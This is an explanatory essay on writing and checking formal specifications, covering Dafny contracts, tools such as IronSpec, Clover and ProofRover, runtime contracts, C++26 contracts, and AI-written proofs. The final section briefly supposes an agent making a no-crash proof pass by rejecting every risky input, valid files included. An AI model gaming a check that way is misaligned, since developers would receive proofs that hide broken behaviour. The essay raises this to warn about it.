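| Check | Question for `Leftmost` | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try known examples | For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, does it accept 1 and reject 3? | Either kind of fault on that input | Faults on other inputs |
| Prove a simple consequence | If the first element is k, must the answer be 0? | A missing condition | Conditions that nobody thought to derive |
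| Look for an allowed input | Does the precondition allow [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]? | A precondition that excludes ordinary inputs | One that excludes only rare inputs |
| Test for a unique output | Can two different answers both be acceptable? | A postcondition that is too weak | A unique answer that is wrong |
| Compare two specifications | Does each one imply the other? | A mistake in only one of them | A mistake in both |

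People usually write down only correct outputs, and a specification that accepts them all may still be too weak to rule out wrong ones. In Dafny, a person can check for this by writing a small test method that calls `Leftmost` on the example and asserts that the answer is 1. Dafny uses only the contract of `Leftmost` to verify the call, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract excludes every other answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a small study that used assertions like this to check contracts written by seven master's students.

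A contradictory postcondition also passes that test, as well as any attempt to prove a consequence of it, because anything follows from a contradiction. With either check, people also need to confirm that the specification accepts at least one correct output.

The precondition check can miss errors in a similar way. A tool that searches for any valid input would find the empty array and accept the faulty `requires` line, even though the line allows no other input. It's better to test the line with an input the person expects to use.

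A specification that allows more than one output for the same input may do so deliberately, as in the task-ordering example. A tool can show the person two such outputs and let them decide whether both are acceptable. It can also show an output on which two specifications disagree. If one requires the leftmost match and the other allows any match, the answer 3 for k = 20 satisfies only the second. The person can then choose between the specifications by deciding whether 3 is acceptable, without reading either one.

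### Mistakes in experts' specifications

Specifications written by experienced people also fail such checks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that tests on generated inputs flagged as too weak about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, examined the Dafny specifications of six open-source verified systems, including a file server and Amazon's encryption library. They found ten mistakes, with at least one in each system, and the systems' developers confirmed them. Three methods gave the first hint:

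| Method | What it does | Mistakes first spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity check | Looks for outputs that no postcondition constrains, and for postconditions that ignore the input | 5 |
| Spec-testing proof | Proves that the specification accepts or rejects one chosen case | 3 |
| Specification mutation | Makes small changes to the specification and reruns the existing proof | 2 |

The sanity check needs only the text of the specification, not a verifier or finished code. It led to the discovery that the contract for Amazon's encryption method would accept an implementation that returned a single zero byte for every message. The real code appeared to be correct, but the proof didn't guarantee that it was.

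A spec-testing proof resembles a unit test. If `Post` stands for the four `ensures` lines of `Leftmost`, rewritten for sequences, this one confirms that they reject a later match:

```dafny
lemma RejectsLaterMatch()
  ensures !Post([10, 20, 20, 20, 30], 20, 3)
{
  assert [10, 20, 20, 20, 30][1] == 20;
}
```

The line in braces is a hint for the solver. If the proof fails, the solver may need more help or the specification may be wrong. Goldweber and colleagues therefore recommend removing the `!` and trying again. If Dafny can now prove that the specification accepts 3, then 3 is a definite counterexample. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for small practice specifications, and 21 of them needed hints, averaging under two lines each.

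Specification mutation changes the specification and leaves the code alone, the reverse of the usual mutation test. Suppose the last line of `Leftmost` required every earlier element to satisfy `a[i] <= k` instead of `a[i] != k`. Every element before a match in a sorted array already satisfies this, so the line would add nothing. If the tool changes `<=` to `<`, the contract becomes stricter but the existing code still verifies, so the code must do something that the looser contract didn't require. The person can look at an output that only the looser contract allows, such as 3 for k = 20, and decide whether it's acceptable. Across all the specifications tested, 61 changes survived in this way, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them false alarms.

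The three mistakes found through spec-testing proofs were all in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification has to describe what a malicious server can do. It wrongly stopped attackers from copying signatures out of some messages they had received, and it also let them use honest servers' signatures that they had never received.

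These errors masked each other, so the safety proof succeeded. Goldweber and colleagues checked the assumptions one at a time. When they removed the unrealistic restriction, the proof failed, and they could construct a case in which the protocol as specified was unsafe.

### Comparing code, specification and description

Other tools automate the comparison between different statements of the same intent. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, started from three: Dafny code, its pre- and postconditions, and an English description. GPT-4 tried to reconstruct each one from the others, and a program had to pass six checks:

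- **Code and contract.** Dafny verifies the code. GPT-4 also writes new code from the contract, which must give the same outputs as the original on five inputs.
- **Contract and description.** GPT-4 writes a new contract from the description, and Dafny must prove it equivalent to the original. GPT-4 also describes the contract in English and compares the two descriptions.
- **Description and code.** GPT-4 writes new code from the description and a new description from the code, and Clover compares each with the original.

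If the contract for `Leftmost` lacked its last line but the description said "leftmost", the new contract would probably include the missing condition. Dafny could not then prove the two contracts equivalent, so Clover would reject the program.

On 60 textbook programs, Clover accepted 75% of the correct versions, or 87% when each check was allowed ten attempts. It accepted none of the 240 versions with deliberate errors. GPT-4 also had 20 attempts to write code and contracts from each of the 60 descriptions. It succeeded at least once for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct attempt for 39 of those 41, and it never accepted an incorrect one.

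These results are for GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, but the pattern is still informative. When only the contract was too weak, Dafny's comparison of two contracts rejected all 60 faulty versions. GPT-4 was much less reliable at comparing English descriptions because it often overlooked missing information.

Even with better models, Clover can't detect an edge case that the code, the contract and the description all miss, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The zero result doesn't cover such cases, because they left out faulty versions in which all three were wrong. Clover also requires every input to have a unique correct output, so it can't handle tasks with several right answers, such as some ordering problems.

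*Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, which tries to repair disagreements as well as report them. A model writes code and a specification, and tests can serve as a third statement of intent. ProofRover keeps whatever these agree on, changes the rest until the code verifies, and translates the final specification into English for the person to inspect.

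In ProofRover's main example, the code returns the position of the first odd number in an array, or -1 if there is none. The model's postcondition left out the -1 case and always required an odd number at the returned position. ProofRover repairs this by applying the condition only if the position is inside the array. Given a test on [2, 2, 4], it adds a condition that the answer must be -1 if every number is even.

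The code and the specification now agree, but a method that always returned -1 would also satisfy the specification. Another test reveals this problem because it requires an answer of at least 0 for [2, 3, 4]. Tests marked as trusted can also do harm if they are wrong. If a person mistakenly writes a trusted test that gives minus the length of the array as the answer for [2, 2, 4], ProofRover changes both the specification and the code to match.

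*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), presented at the programming languages conference PLDI, uses examples earlier, while the specification is still incomplete. A model writes the top-level condition first and leaves its parts as English descriptions to formalise later. After each step, a solver tests the unfinished specification against the person's examples. The solver can assume anything about the missing parts, so if it still can't make an example come out right, the mistake must be in what the model has already written.

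Expecto has a model write a specification in parts, which a solver checks against examples. In one problem, a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether a single bomb can clear all the walls from a grid and, if so, where to place it. The example is a grid with a single cell, and the correct position is row 1, column 1. If the model numbers the rows from 0, the solver rejects that part of the specification before the model has defined what the bomb destroys. On short programming problems, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as methods that write the whole specification in one step.

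### How well people read specifications

ProofRover's last step relies on the person noticing anything wrong in the result, but experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two co-authors showed 86 Python programmers short functions with descriptions and postconditions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

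One function returned the elements shared by two lists, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition amounts to this:

```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                      if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct answer is [1]. The expression on the right produces [1, 1] because it keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so the postcondition rejects the correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong.

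This study counted a postcondition as incorrect if it was too strong, but not if it was too weak. The programmers rated separately how completely each postcondition described the function, and those ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of mutants that the postcondition rejected. People could tell strong postconditions from weak ones only slightly better than chance, so their judgment is a poor safeguard against weak postconditions, which let wrong code verify.

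English explanations didn't help on average. Programmers judged 54.3% of cases correctly with a comment that left out part of the postcondition, compared with 62.7% without a comment, although that difference may be due to chance. They were significantly more confident with the incomplete comment. A tool that translates a specification back into English could therefore make people more willing to approve it without helping them judge it correctly.

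In a follow-up think-aloud study, ten programmers did better when they could match each part of the postcondition to a part of the description. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, by Ye, Yang and colleagues, describes a system that traces a Lean specification to individual requirements, which might make this matching easier.

Results for temporal logic, which states rules about how things change over time, are no better. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether every route that obeyed the rules would win. On average, 45% of their answers were right. The correct answer was yes for half of the rule sets, so always answering yes would have scored about 50%. Participants answered yes too often, and those who knew formal methods did only somewhat better. Translating the formulas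 into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

Part of the difficulty is the notation. In linear temporal logic, for example, "red → stop" applies only to the first moment, and the rule needs the operator G ("globally") to apply at every moment. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people misunderstand such formulas. According to Siu and colleagues, students and researchers sometimes overlooked G or added it by mistake, but they were fairly good at translating formulas into English. Working out everything a rule allows seems to be harder than saying what it means.

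People are also poor judges of their own ability. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read proofs about algorithms, and found that neither their preparation nor their own reports reliably indicated how well they had done.

No experiment appears to have measured how well people judge Dafny or Lean contracts written by models. The closest evidence is that expert reviewers labelled the shared-elements contract strong, even though returning an empty list always satisfies it.

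### Judging examples instead

The evidence on judging examples is more encouraging, but there is less of it. Lahiri cites a study of TiCoder, the tool that asks users about examples, in which 15 professional developers judged generated code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. These percentages aren't comparable with Kaufman and Murali's, which measured judgements of postconditions rather than code. A proper comparison would show the same people the same faults, once as a postcondition and once as an example.

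Who finds the examples may also matter. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) repeated the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 people and simpler yes-or-no answers. Two groups had to draw routes to support each answer, and for one of them the software checked that the routes obeyed the rules. These two groups scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing. The difference wasn't significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

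Those participants had to find a revealing route themselves, whereas TiCoder's users only had to say yes or no to an example the tool selected. This suggests that software should find revealing examples for people to judge.

### Do examples only move the problem?

One objection to checking a specification against examples is that it may pass every example and still not say what the person meant in cases the examples don't cover.

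In Kaufman and Murali's study, the two examples that came with the shared-elements function's description don't expose the faulty postcondition, because neither has a repeated number in the first list. Similarly, Expecto's single-cell grid catches a model that counts from 0, but not one that swaps rows and columns.

Testing a specification in varied ways reduces these gaps. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 21 spec-testing proofs for a sorting function and tried them on ten faulty specifications. Together the proofs exposed every fault, but two of them tested such easy cases that they exposed none.

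Defenders of these checks can also reply, as Fonseca and colleagues do for verified code, that independent errors rarely coincide. As an invented example, suppose 20% of specifications are wrong and the examples miss 30% of the mistakes. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 6% of specifications are wrong and go undetected.

This reply is much weaker when one model writes both the specification and the examples, as it is when one model writes both the code and the specification. Suppose half of the wrong specifications come from misreading the request, and the model's examples repeat the misreading. The examples then miss all of that half, and 13% of specifications are wrong and undetected, more than twice as many as before. Having the model check its own work doesn't solve this, because GPT-5.3 Codex approved about a quarter of its own wrong specifications.

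Asking the model for several specifications and comparing them can reveal disagreements, but it can miss a mistake that the model repeats in all of them. Baldonado (2024), in *Semantic performance-analysis of LLM-based autoformalization*, therefore distinguishes whether a model's specifications are consistent from whether they match the intended one.

A person can sometimes detect a mistake that the code, specification and examples share. If a model writes all three to allow any match, a test for a unique output will show that both 1 and 3 are acceptable for k = 20, and the person can say that only 1 is right. But if the model has misread "leftmost" as "rightmost" in all three, they agree and the output is unique, so this test won't reveal the mistake. The person will find it only by seeing an example with a repeated number and noticing that the answer should be 1.

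## What do contracts checked at run time offer?

When a program checks its contract as it runs, a wrong answer causes a visible failure instead of passing silently to whatever uses it next. This works only if the contract rules out the wrong answer.

Here is the leftmost-position function in Python, with a common mistake in the search and the postcondition written as assertions at the end:

```python
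def leftmost(a, k):
    lo, hi, pos = 0, len(a), -1
    while lo < hi and pos == -1:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] == k:
            pos = mid          # mistake: stops at any match
        elif a[mid] < k:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid

    if pos == -1:
        assert k not in a
    else:
        assert 0 <= pos < len(a)
        assert a[pos] == k
        assert k not in a[:pos]
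    return pos
```

The function correctly returns 1 on [10, 20, 30] with k = 20. On [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the search stops at position 2. The last assertion then checks the elements before that position, finds a 20, and raises an error, so the caller never receives the wrong answer.

The range check is needed because Python counts negative positions from the end of a list. Without it, the other two assertions would accept -4 as an answer for the longer list.

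If Q is the postcondition, runtime checks guarantee that Q(x, y) is true whenever the function returns y for an input x. A proof of total correctness also guarantees that the function returns such a y for every valid x. Runtime checks don't guarantee that the function returns an answer, since it may stop with an error or loop forever. They also work only while enabled, and Python skips every `assert` when run with the `-O` option.

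### What a program can check

A "for all" over the positions in an array is easy to run as a loop, which is how Agarwal and colleagues made many Verus specifications executable. Other conditions are harder. Suppose a model writes a function that compresses files:

| Condition | Can the program check it? |
|---|---|
| Decompressing the result gives back the original | Yes, by decompressing it |
| No shorter file would decompress to the original | Only in theory, since a 100-byte result has more than 10^238 shorter rivals |
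| Decompression never crashes on a file of any length | No, because there are infinitely many files |

Postconditions may also refer to values from before the call. If a function sorts a list in place, the program has to copy the list first:

```python
before = list(a)
sort_in_place(a)
assert a == sorted(before)
```

Writing `before = a` would give the same list a second name instead of copying it. The assertion would then accept a function that deleted every element, because an empty list is sorted.

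This assertion also sorts the list a second time, so the check takes about as long as the function. For a binary search, the check can take far longer than the search itself, because `k not in a` may have to look at every element. Checking the Dafny precondition literally, by comparing every pair, would take about 20 billion comparisons on 200,000 elements, while comparing only neighbours takes 199,999.

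A condition that is faster to check sometimes guarantees the same property. In a sorted array, `pos == 0 or a[pos - 1] < k` confirms with one comparison that no earlier element equals k. But this relies on the array being sorted, and checking that takes a full pass.

### Who is at fault

The caller must satisfy the precondition and the function's body must satisfy the postcondition, so a failed check suggests where to look for the bug, although the contract itself may be wrong.

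The function above doesn't check its precondition that the list is sorted, so a failed assertion can point to the wrong code. On the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] with k = 3, the function fails the last assertion. A correct binary search would fail it too, because the caller broke the precondition. Checking the order on entry would show that the error is in the caller.

The program must then respond to the failure. Stopping is usually the safest response to a bug of unknown extent. If an alternative exists, the program can use that instead. Here, it could catch the error and search the list from left to right, which is slower but also works on unsorted lists. Logging the failure and continuing suits a trial period, when people don't yet trust the contract.

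### Contracts in different languages

Eiffel has had contracts from the start, and other languages have added them in various ways:

| Language | How programmers write contracts | Values from before the call | How tools check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | `require`, `ensure` and `invariant` | `old` | At run time |
| Java with JML | Special comments | `\old` | At run time or by proof |
| Ada and SPARK | `Pre` and `Post` on a declaration | `'Old` | At run time, or by proof in SPARK, a subset of Ada |
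| Python | `assert`, or a library such as icontract | A copy, or `OLD` in icontract | At run time |
| C++26 | `pre`, `post` and `contract_assert` | Not yet built in | At run time, depending on build settings |

The C++ version has caused a long dispute, mainly because whoever builds the program can switch the checks off. There are four modes:

- **Ignore** skips the check.
- **Observe** reports a failure and continues.
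- **Enforce** reports a failure and ends the program.
- **Quick-enforce** ends the program immediately.

think-cell's *Trip Report* illustrates the difficulty with a function that returns the absolute value of an integer. Its precondition excludes the lowest possible integer, whose positive counterpart is too large to represent. Suppose two source files include this function, and only one of them is built with checks. The finished program may keep a single copy of the function, and it may be the unchecked one.

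*Contract concerns* (Hava, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) objects that the C++26 contracts design is too large and untried, and that even experts would struggle to tell which checks are active. Its nine authors include Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++. In reply, *C++26 Contract Assertions, Reasserted* (Doumler, Berne and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ignored contract is no worse than no contract, and that programmers will leave checks out of code that must run fast unless they can disable those checks.

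The reply about speed is convincing, but a contract is "no worse than none" only if nobody relies on it. A programmer who trusts `pre` to stop a dangerous input may leave out the ordinary `if` statement that would have stopped it.

National standards bodies raised similar objections, and the first international approval ballot for C++26 failed. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that earlier C++ ballots had always been unanimous. In November 2026 the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to keep contracts and add a label for checks that nobody can switch off:

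```cpp
using namespace std::contracts::controls;

inline int abs(int x)
  pre<enforced>(x != INT_MIN)
  post(result: result >= 0)
{
  return x < 0 ? -x : x;
}
```

The program now always checks the precondition, but the build settings still determine whether it checks the postcondition. This addresses the main safety objection, though not the complaints about size and complexity. The revised standard still has to pass a second ballot.

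### What programmers put in contracts

Contracts in real projects tend to be simple. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java, all chosen because they used contracts. In two thirds of them, at least a third of the functions had a precondition or postcondition.

Most contracts included a check that some object exists, which appeared in 80% to 96% of preconditions in the C# projects and in 36% to 93% in the Eiffel projects. The quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" almost never appeared in preconditions or postconditions. Three of the five conditions in the Dafny contract for `Leftmost` use "for all", so a typical contract would leave out most of what the person wants.

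The functions' code changed much more often than their contracts. This is encouraging for AI-generated code, because a model may rewrite a function many times while the person's contract stays the same. But simple contracts have less in them to change, so stronger ones might need more upkeep.

### Running contracts on generated inputs

A runtime check has to wait for an input that exposes a bug, whereas a property-based test goes looking for one. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test for `leftmost` needs only a few lines:

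```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9)), st.integers(0, 9))
def test_leftmost(numbers, k):
    leftmost(sorted(numbers), k)
```

The test contains no expected answers, because the assertions inside `leftmost` check each result. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default and then simplifies any failing input it finds. For the faulty search, it can reduce the input to the list [0, 0] with k = 0, where the function finds position 1 instead of 0.

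Drawing numbers from 0 to 9 makes repeats and matches with k common. If the test drew them evenly from all 32-bit integers, k would appear in a ten-element list only about once in 430 million tries. Sorting each list also avoids wasted tries, since ten different numbers in random order are sorted only about once in 3,628,800 tries.

### Stronger contracts found twice as many bugs

Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, measured how much a contract's strength matters in this kind of testing. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library already in use for more than 20 years, and made a second version with the same code but much stronger postconditions and invariants. They left nearly all the preconditions alone so that both versions accepted almost the same inputs.

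One function inserts a list into another at a marked position. Its original postcondition required the lengths to add up and the marker to stay in place. The stronger postcondition specified the whole result as the part before the marker, then the inserted list, then the rest. With the marker before the first letter of "fold", inserting "un" should give "unfold", but the function produced "funold". This satisfies the original postcondition because the length is right and the marker hasn't moved.

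A tool called AutoTest ran about 87 million random tests in total, using preconditions to select valid calls and the other contracts to judge the results:

| | Original contracts | Stronger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Failures caused by earlier, undetected corruption | 12 | 1 |
| Mistakes in the contracts | 15 | 0 |

Of the real faults, 62 came to light only with the stronger contracts. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 faults found across both versions. (The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the team had already tested and corrected the new contracts.)

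The second row concerns whether testing reports a fault in the routine that caused it. In one class, `replace` could put a duplicate into a set without any check failing. A later call to `remove` then failed because it deleted only one of the two copies. The stronger invariant forbade duplicates, so testing reported the fault in `replace` instead.

Writing and adjusting the stronger contracts took about five person-weeks. Polikarpova and colleagues estimate that this effort uncovered about four faults per day of work, although the figure is between two and three if only the 62 new faults count. The ratio of contract text to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46. In a smaller C# experiment, a bachelor's student spent 58 hours learning the method and writing contracts for nine classes, and testing then found nine faults.

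The stronger checks didn't slow testing overall. In the same time, AutoTest ran 44.4 million tests with them and 42.5 million with the original contracts. But the difference varied widely by class. The number of tests fell from 4.3 million to 0.9 million for integer intervals and rose from 1.0 million to 3.2 million for one kind of stack.

These figures are a poor guide to the overhead in everyday use. Many of the strong contracts have to go through the whole structure, which takes longer as the structure grows, and random tests mostly build small lists and trees. The figures also give the overhead relative to simpler contracts rather than to none. Data structures suit this method unusually well, because a list has an obvious mathematical description and most business software doesn't.

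### Contracts written by models

Models can write some of these contracts. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write postconditions that caught real Java bugs, and *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to class invariants in C++. An example of a class invariant is that the two subtrees of any node in a balanced search tree differ in height by at most one.

The method has four steps:

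1. GPT-4o reads the class and writes candidate invariants.
2. It also writes sequences of calls to the class, without expected results.
3. A script adds a check of each invariant to the start and end of every public method.
4. The calls run. The model gets up to three chances to repair an invariant that fails, and the script then discards it if it still fails.

On nine standard data structures, 77% of the invariants passed a separate set of tests without this filtering, and all of them passed with it. The invariants also caught 118 of the 1,057 mutants that ordinary unit tests missed. In one of the 118, the limit on how full a hash table may get was -0.75 instead of 0.75, which broke an invariant that the limit must be positive.

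Daikon, an older tool, infers invariants only from test runs, so it can report invariants that hold only in those tests. For example, it reported that a vector's elements are always in increasing order because the tests happened to add them that way. GPT-4o could also use names, comments and general knowledge of data structures.

In a larger trial, GPT-4o wrote 56 invariants for a 1,635-line class in Z3, the solver that Dafny uses. One of Z3's authors judged 11 distinct invariants correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written. Another 16 were correct but useless, such as checks that the compiler already makes.

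The filtering relies on the code being correct, and Sun and colleagues fixed a few bugs in their data structures before they began. This limits its use on new AI-generated code. If a model writes a set that can hold duplicates, a correct invariant forbidding them may fail in step 4, and the script may discard it as incorrect. Anyone looking for bugs should also check the discarded invariants.

Deriving properties from the person's requirements avoids this problem, because the properties then don't depend on the code. According to Lahiri, tools such as GitHub Spec Kit already organise AI coding around written requirements, but these are in ordinary language that a computer can't check. Amazon's coding tool Kiro goes further and turns requirements into property-based tests. The person should still look at some of the generated inputs and results, in case the model misread a requirement when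 writing both the code and the property.

### When a failure at run time is soon enough

Runtime checks are often enough when a failure does little harm and someone can respond to it. If a script that prepares a monthly report stops with an error, its owner can fix it and run it again. A website can refuse one request and keep serving the others. Both failures do much less harm than a wrong result would.

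A run-time check can prevent damage if it runs before the program does something that can't be undone, but after that it can only report the damage. A program that pays invoices should therefore check the list of payments before it sends any money. A program that removes duplicate customer records can make its changes in a database transaction, check the result, and undo everything if the check fails.

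Some programs can't safely stop. In *Contracts and hardened libraries*, Čukić (2026) calls the reaction to a failed C++ contract quite crude, useful for preventing attacks but less useful for keeping a program working. If a contract fails in a car's brake software, ending the program could be as dangerous as a wrong answer. The designers need a safe fallback, such as a simpler backup controller, or a proof that the failure can't happen.

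Rare inputs are a problem even for programs that can stop when a check fails. Java checks array positions at run time, so the overflow in its binary search caused an error rather than a silent wrong answer. But the check exposed the bug only when someone searched a large enough array, which crashed their program.

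## What do specifications and proofs cost, and what do they find?

Experts used to spend many times longer on a proof than on the code it covered. Models now write most of the proof, and their attempts have exposed hundreds of bugs that testing had missed. People still have to decide what to prove, check that the formal statement means what they intended, and revisit both when the software changes, and that work has shrunk much less.

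| Cost | What it involves for `Leftmost` | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | One `requires` line and four `ensures` lines | When the intent changes |
| Writing the proof | Three invariants, and sometimes hints for the solver | When the code or the specification changes |
| Checking the specification against the intent | Noticing whether the "no earlier match" line is there | When the specification or the intent changes |
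| Keeping everything current | Working out what a change has affected and redoing it | With every change |

### Proofs written by hand

The best-known example is seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures: 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. If a working year has 1,700 hours, the time per line of C was

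20 × 1,700 / 8,700 ≈ 3.9 hours

The seL4 team reported in 2009 that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20, about nine times as much work. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof of another, similar kernel to take about six. People had found 16 defects by using the kernel before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

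Other projects took less work per line of code. According to a post on the Dafny blog, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. IronFleet's two distributed systems have about 5,100 lines of code and 39,000 lines of proof. They took 3.7 person-years, including design and programming, or about an hour and a quarter per line of code. IronFleet used Dafny, whose solver did some of the work that seL4's team had to do by hand. But the projects also proved different things, so the ratios aren't a fair comparison of the tools.

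Amazon took four years to replace its authorization engine with a formally verified one. The engineers wrote the new engine in Dafny and then translated it into Java, because they judged this easier than verifying the existing Java engine. Customers relied on the old engine's exact behaviour, and the proof could not show that the specification matched it, so the engineers also compared the two engines on 10^15 real requests before switching over in 2024.

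### Annotations for a few cents

Models have made proofs of short programs very easy to produce. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) stripped 110 Dafny programs down to the code, the English comments and the tests. Models then had to write the contracts, the invariants and any hints the solver needed. Dafny checked the contracts against the assertions in the tests.

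The original programs had 2,505 lines of code and 1,211 lines of annotations, or about half a line of annotation per line of code. The ratio was 0.17 for programs that check a simple condition and 1.3 for mathematical ones.

| Model | Average cost per call | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 6.80 cents | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.03 cents | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 2.26 cents | 32.7% |
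| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.28 cents | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 4.55 cents | 50.9% |

DeepSeek solved more programs than GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. With up to eight rounds of repair, the two strongest models together solved 98.2%. If a repair costs about as much as a first attempt, a program that needs all eight rounds costs around 41 cents. These models are all about a year old or more, so the price has probably fallen further.

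Small models can do some of this too. The Dafny blog post describes dafny-annotator, which prompts a model for five possible annotations, tries each one everywhere it could legally go in the method, and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. It repeats this up to five times. For example, one program finds the whole-number square root of N by counting r up from 0 until the next square would be larger than N. Dafny can't verify it without help, but can once the invariant `r*r <= N` is added. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dafny-annotator verified 15.7% of 83 such programs before fine-tuning, and 50.6% after the model was fine-tuned on existing programs and artificial ones that cost $10 to produce.

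Those 83 programs came from a set of 326. The other 243 still verified after the researchers deleted all the annotations in them, so people had written some annotations that Dafny didn't need.

### Larger proofs

The time AI saves on larger proofs is harder to measure, because nobody does the same proof twice to compare. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The proof took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is roughly a fourfold saving if the estimate is right, but people often misjudge how long the alternative would have taken.

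category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a similar estimate for a blockchain rule. The property was that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. Proving it for a model of the system took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The developers now wouldn't be surprised if agents did more than 95% of that proof. Five percent of four weeks is one working day.

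A twentyfold cut in proof time would shorten the whole job by a smaller factor. Suppose a team spends a week writing the specification, a week checking it, and four weeks on the proof. The cut would reduce the total from six weeks to just over two, roughly a threefold saving. Better provers would then save little more time, because writing and checking the specification would still take two weeks.

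Supervision also takes time. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Claude Opus 5.5's proofs for VeriContest in October 2026 suggest that short programs now need less expert management. Someone still has to divide a large system into parts and decide what each part must guarantee.

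Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit models well because a nonsensical proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The same argument doesn't work for specifications, because no checker rejects one that describes the wrong behavior.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

The largest project so far avoided most of the work of writing specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries already had fuzz tests.

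A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects. A developer writes a small function, called a harness, that passes the input to the library:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_settings(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

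The harness contains no expected output. It only determines where the input goes, and the fuzzer supplies as many inputs as there is time for. Anthropic and Theorem converted harnesses like this automatically into formal specifications of the form

for every input b under 64 MB, the program exits normally on b

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has about 160 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible share of them.

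The AI-generated proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, the theorem prover formerly called Coq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because people write much shorter proofs, but no team of people could have attempted the work.

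Working on compiled code avoids having to rewrite an old C library in Dafny or Rust first. The proof also doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, because it covers the instructions the compiler produced. It does rely on a formal model of the machine, here RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, and of the Linux environment around it. The proofs leave out multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware.

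Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors instead, and a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't apply to them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. Leip's team also combined models with expert guidance. The x86 instruction set is notably harder to describe formally, but every later proof can reuse the description.

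### How much a narrow property leaves out

"Never crashes" is easy to specify because it means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader. The person writing the specification doesn't have to define the correct image. It is also easy to check that the specification matches the intent, since hardly anyone wants a crash.

The property is correspondingly weak. A version of `Leftmost` that always returns -1 satisfies it, because it never crashes. An agent could also make the proof succeed for a crashing image decoder by rejecting every file that might cause a crash, including valid ones. Developers need their ordinary tests to catch that.

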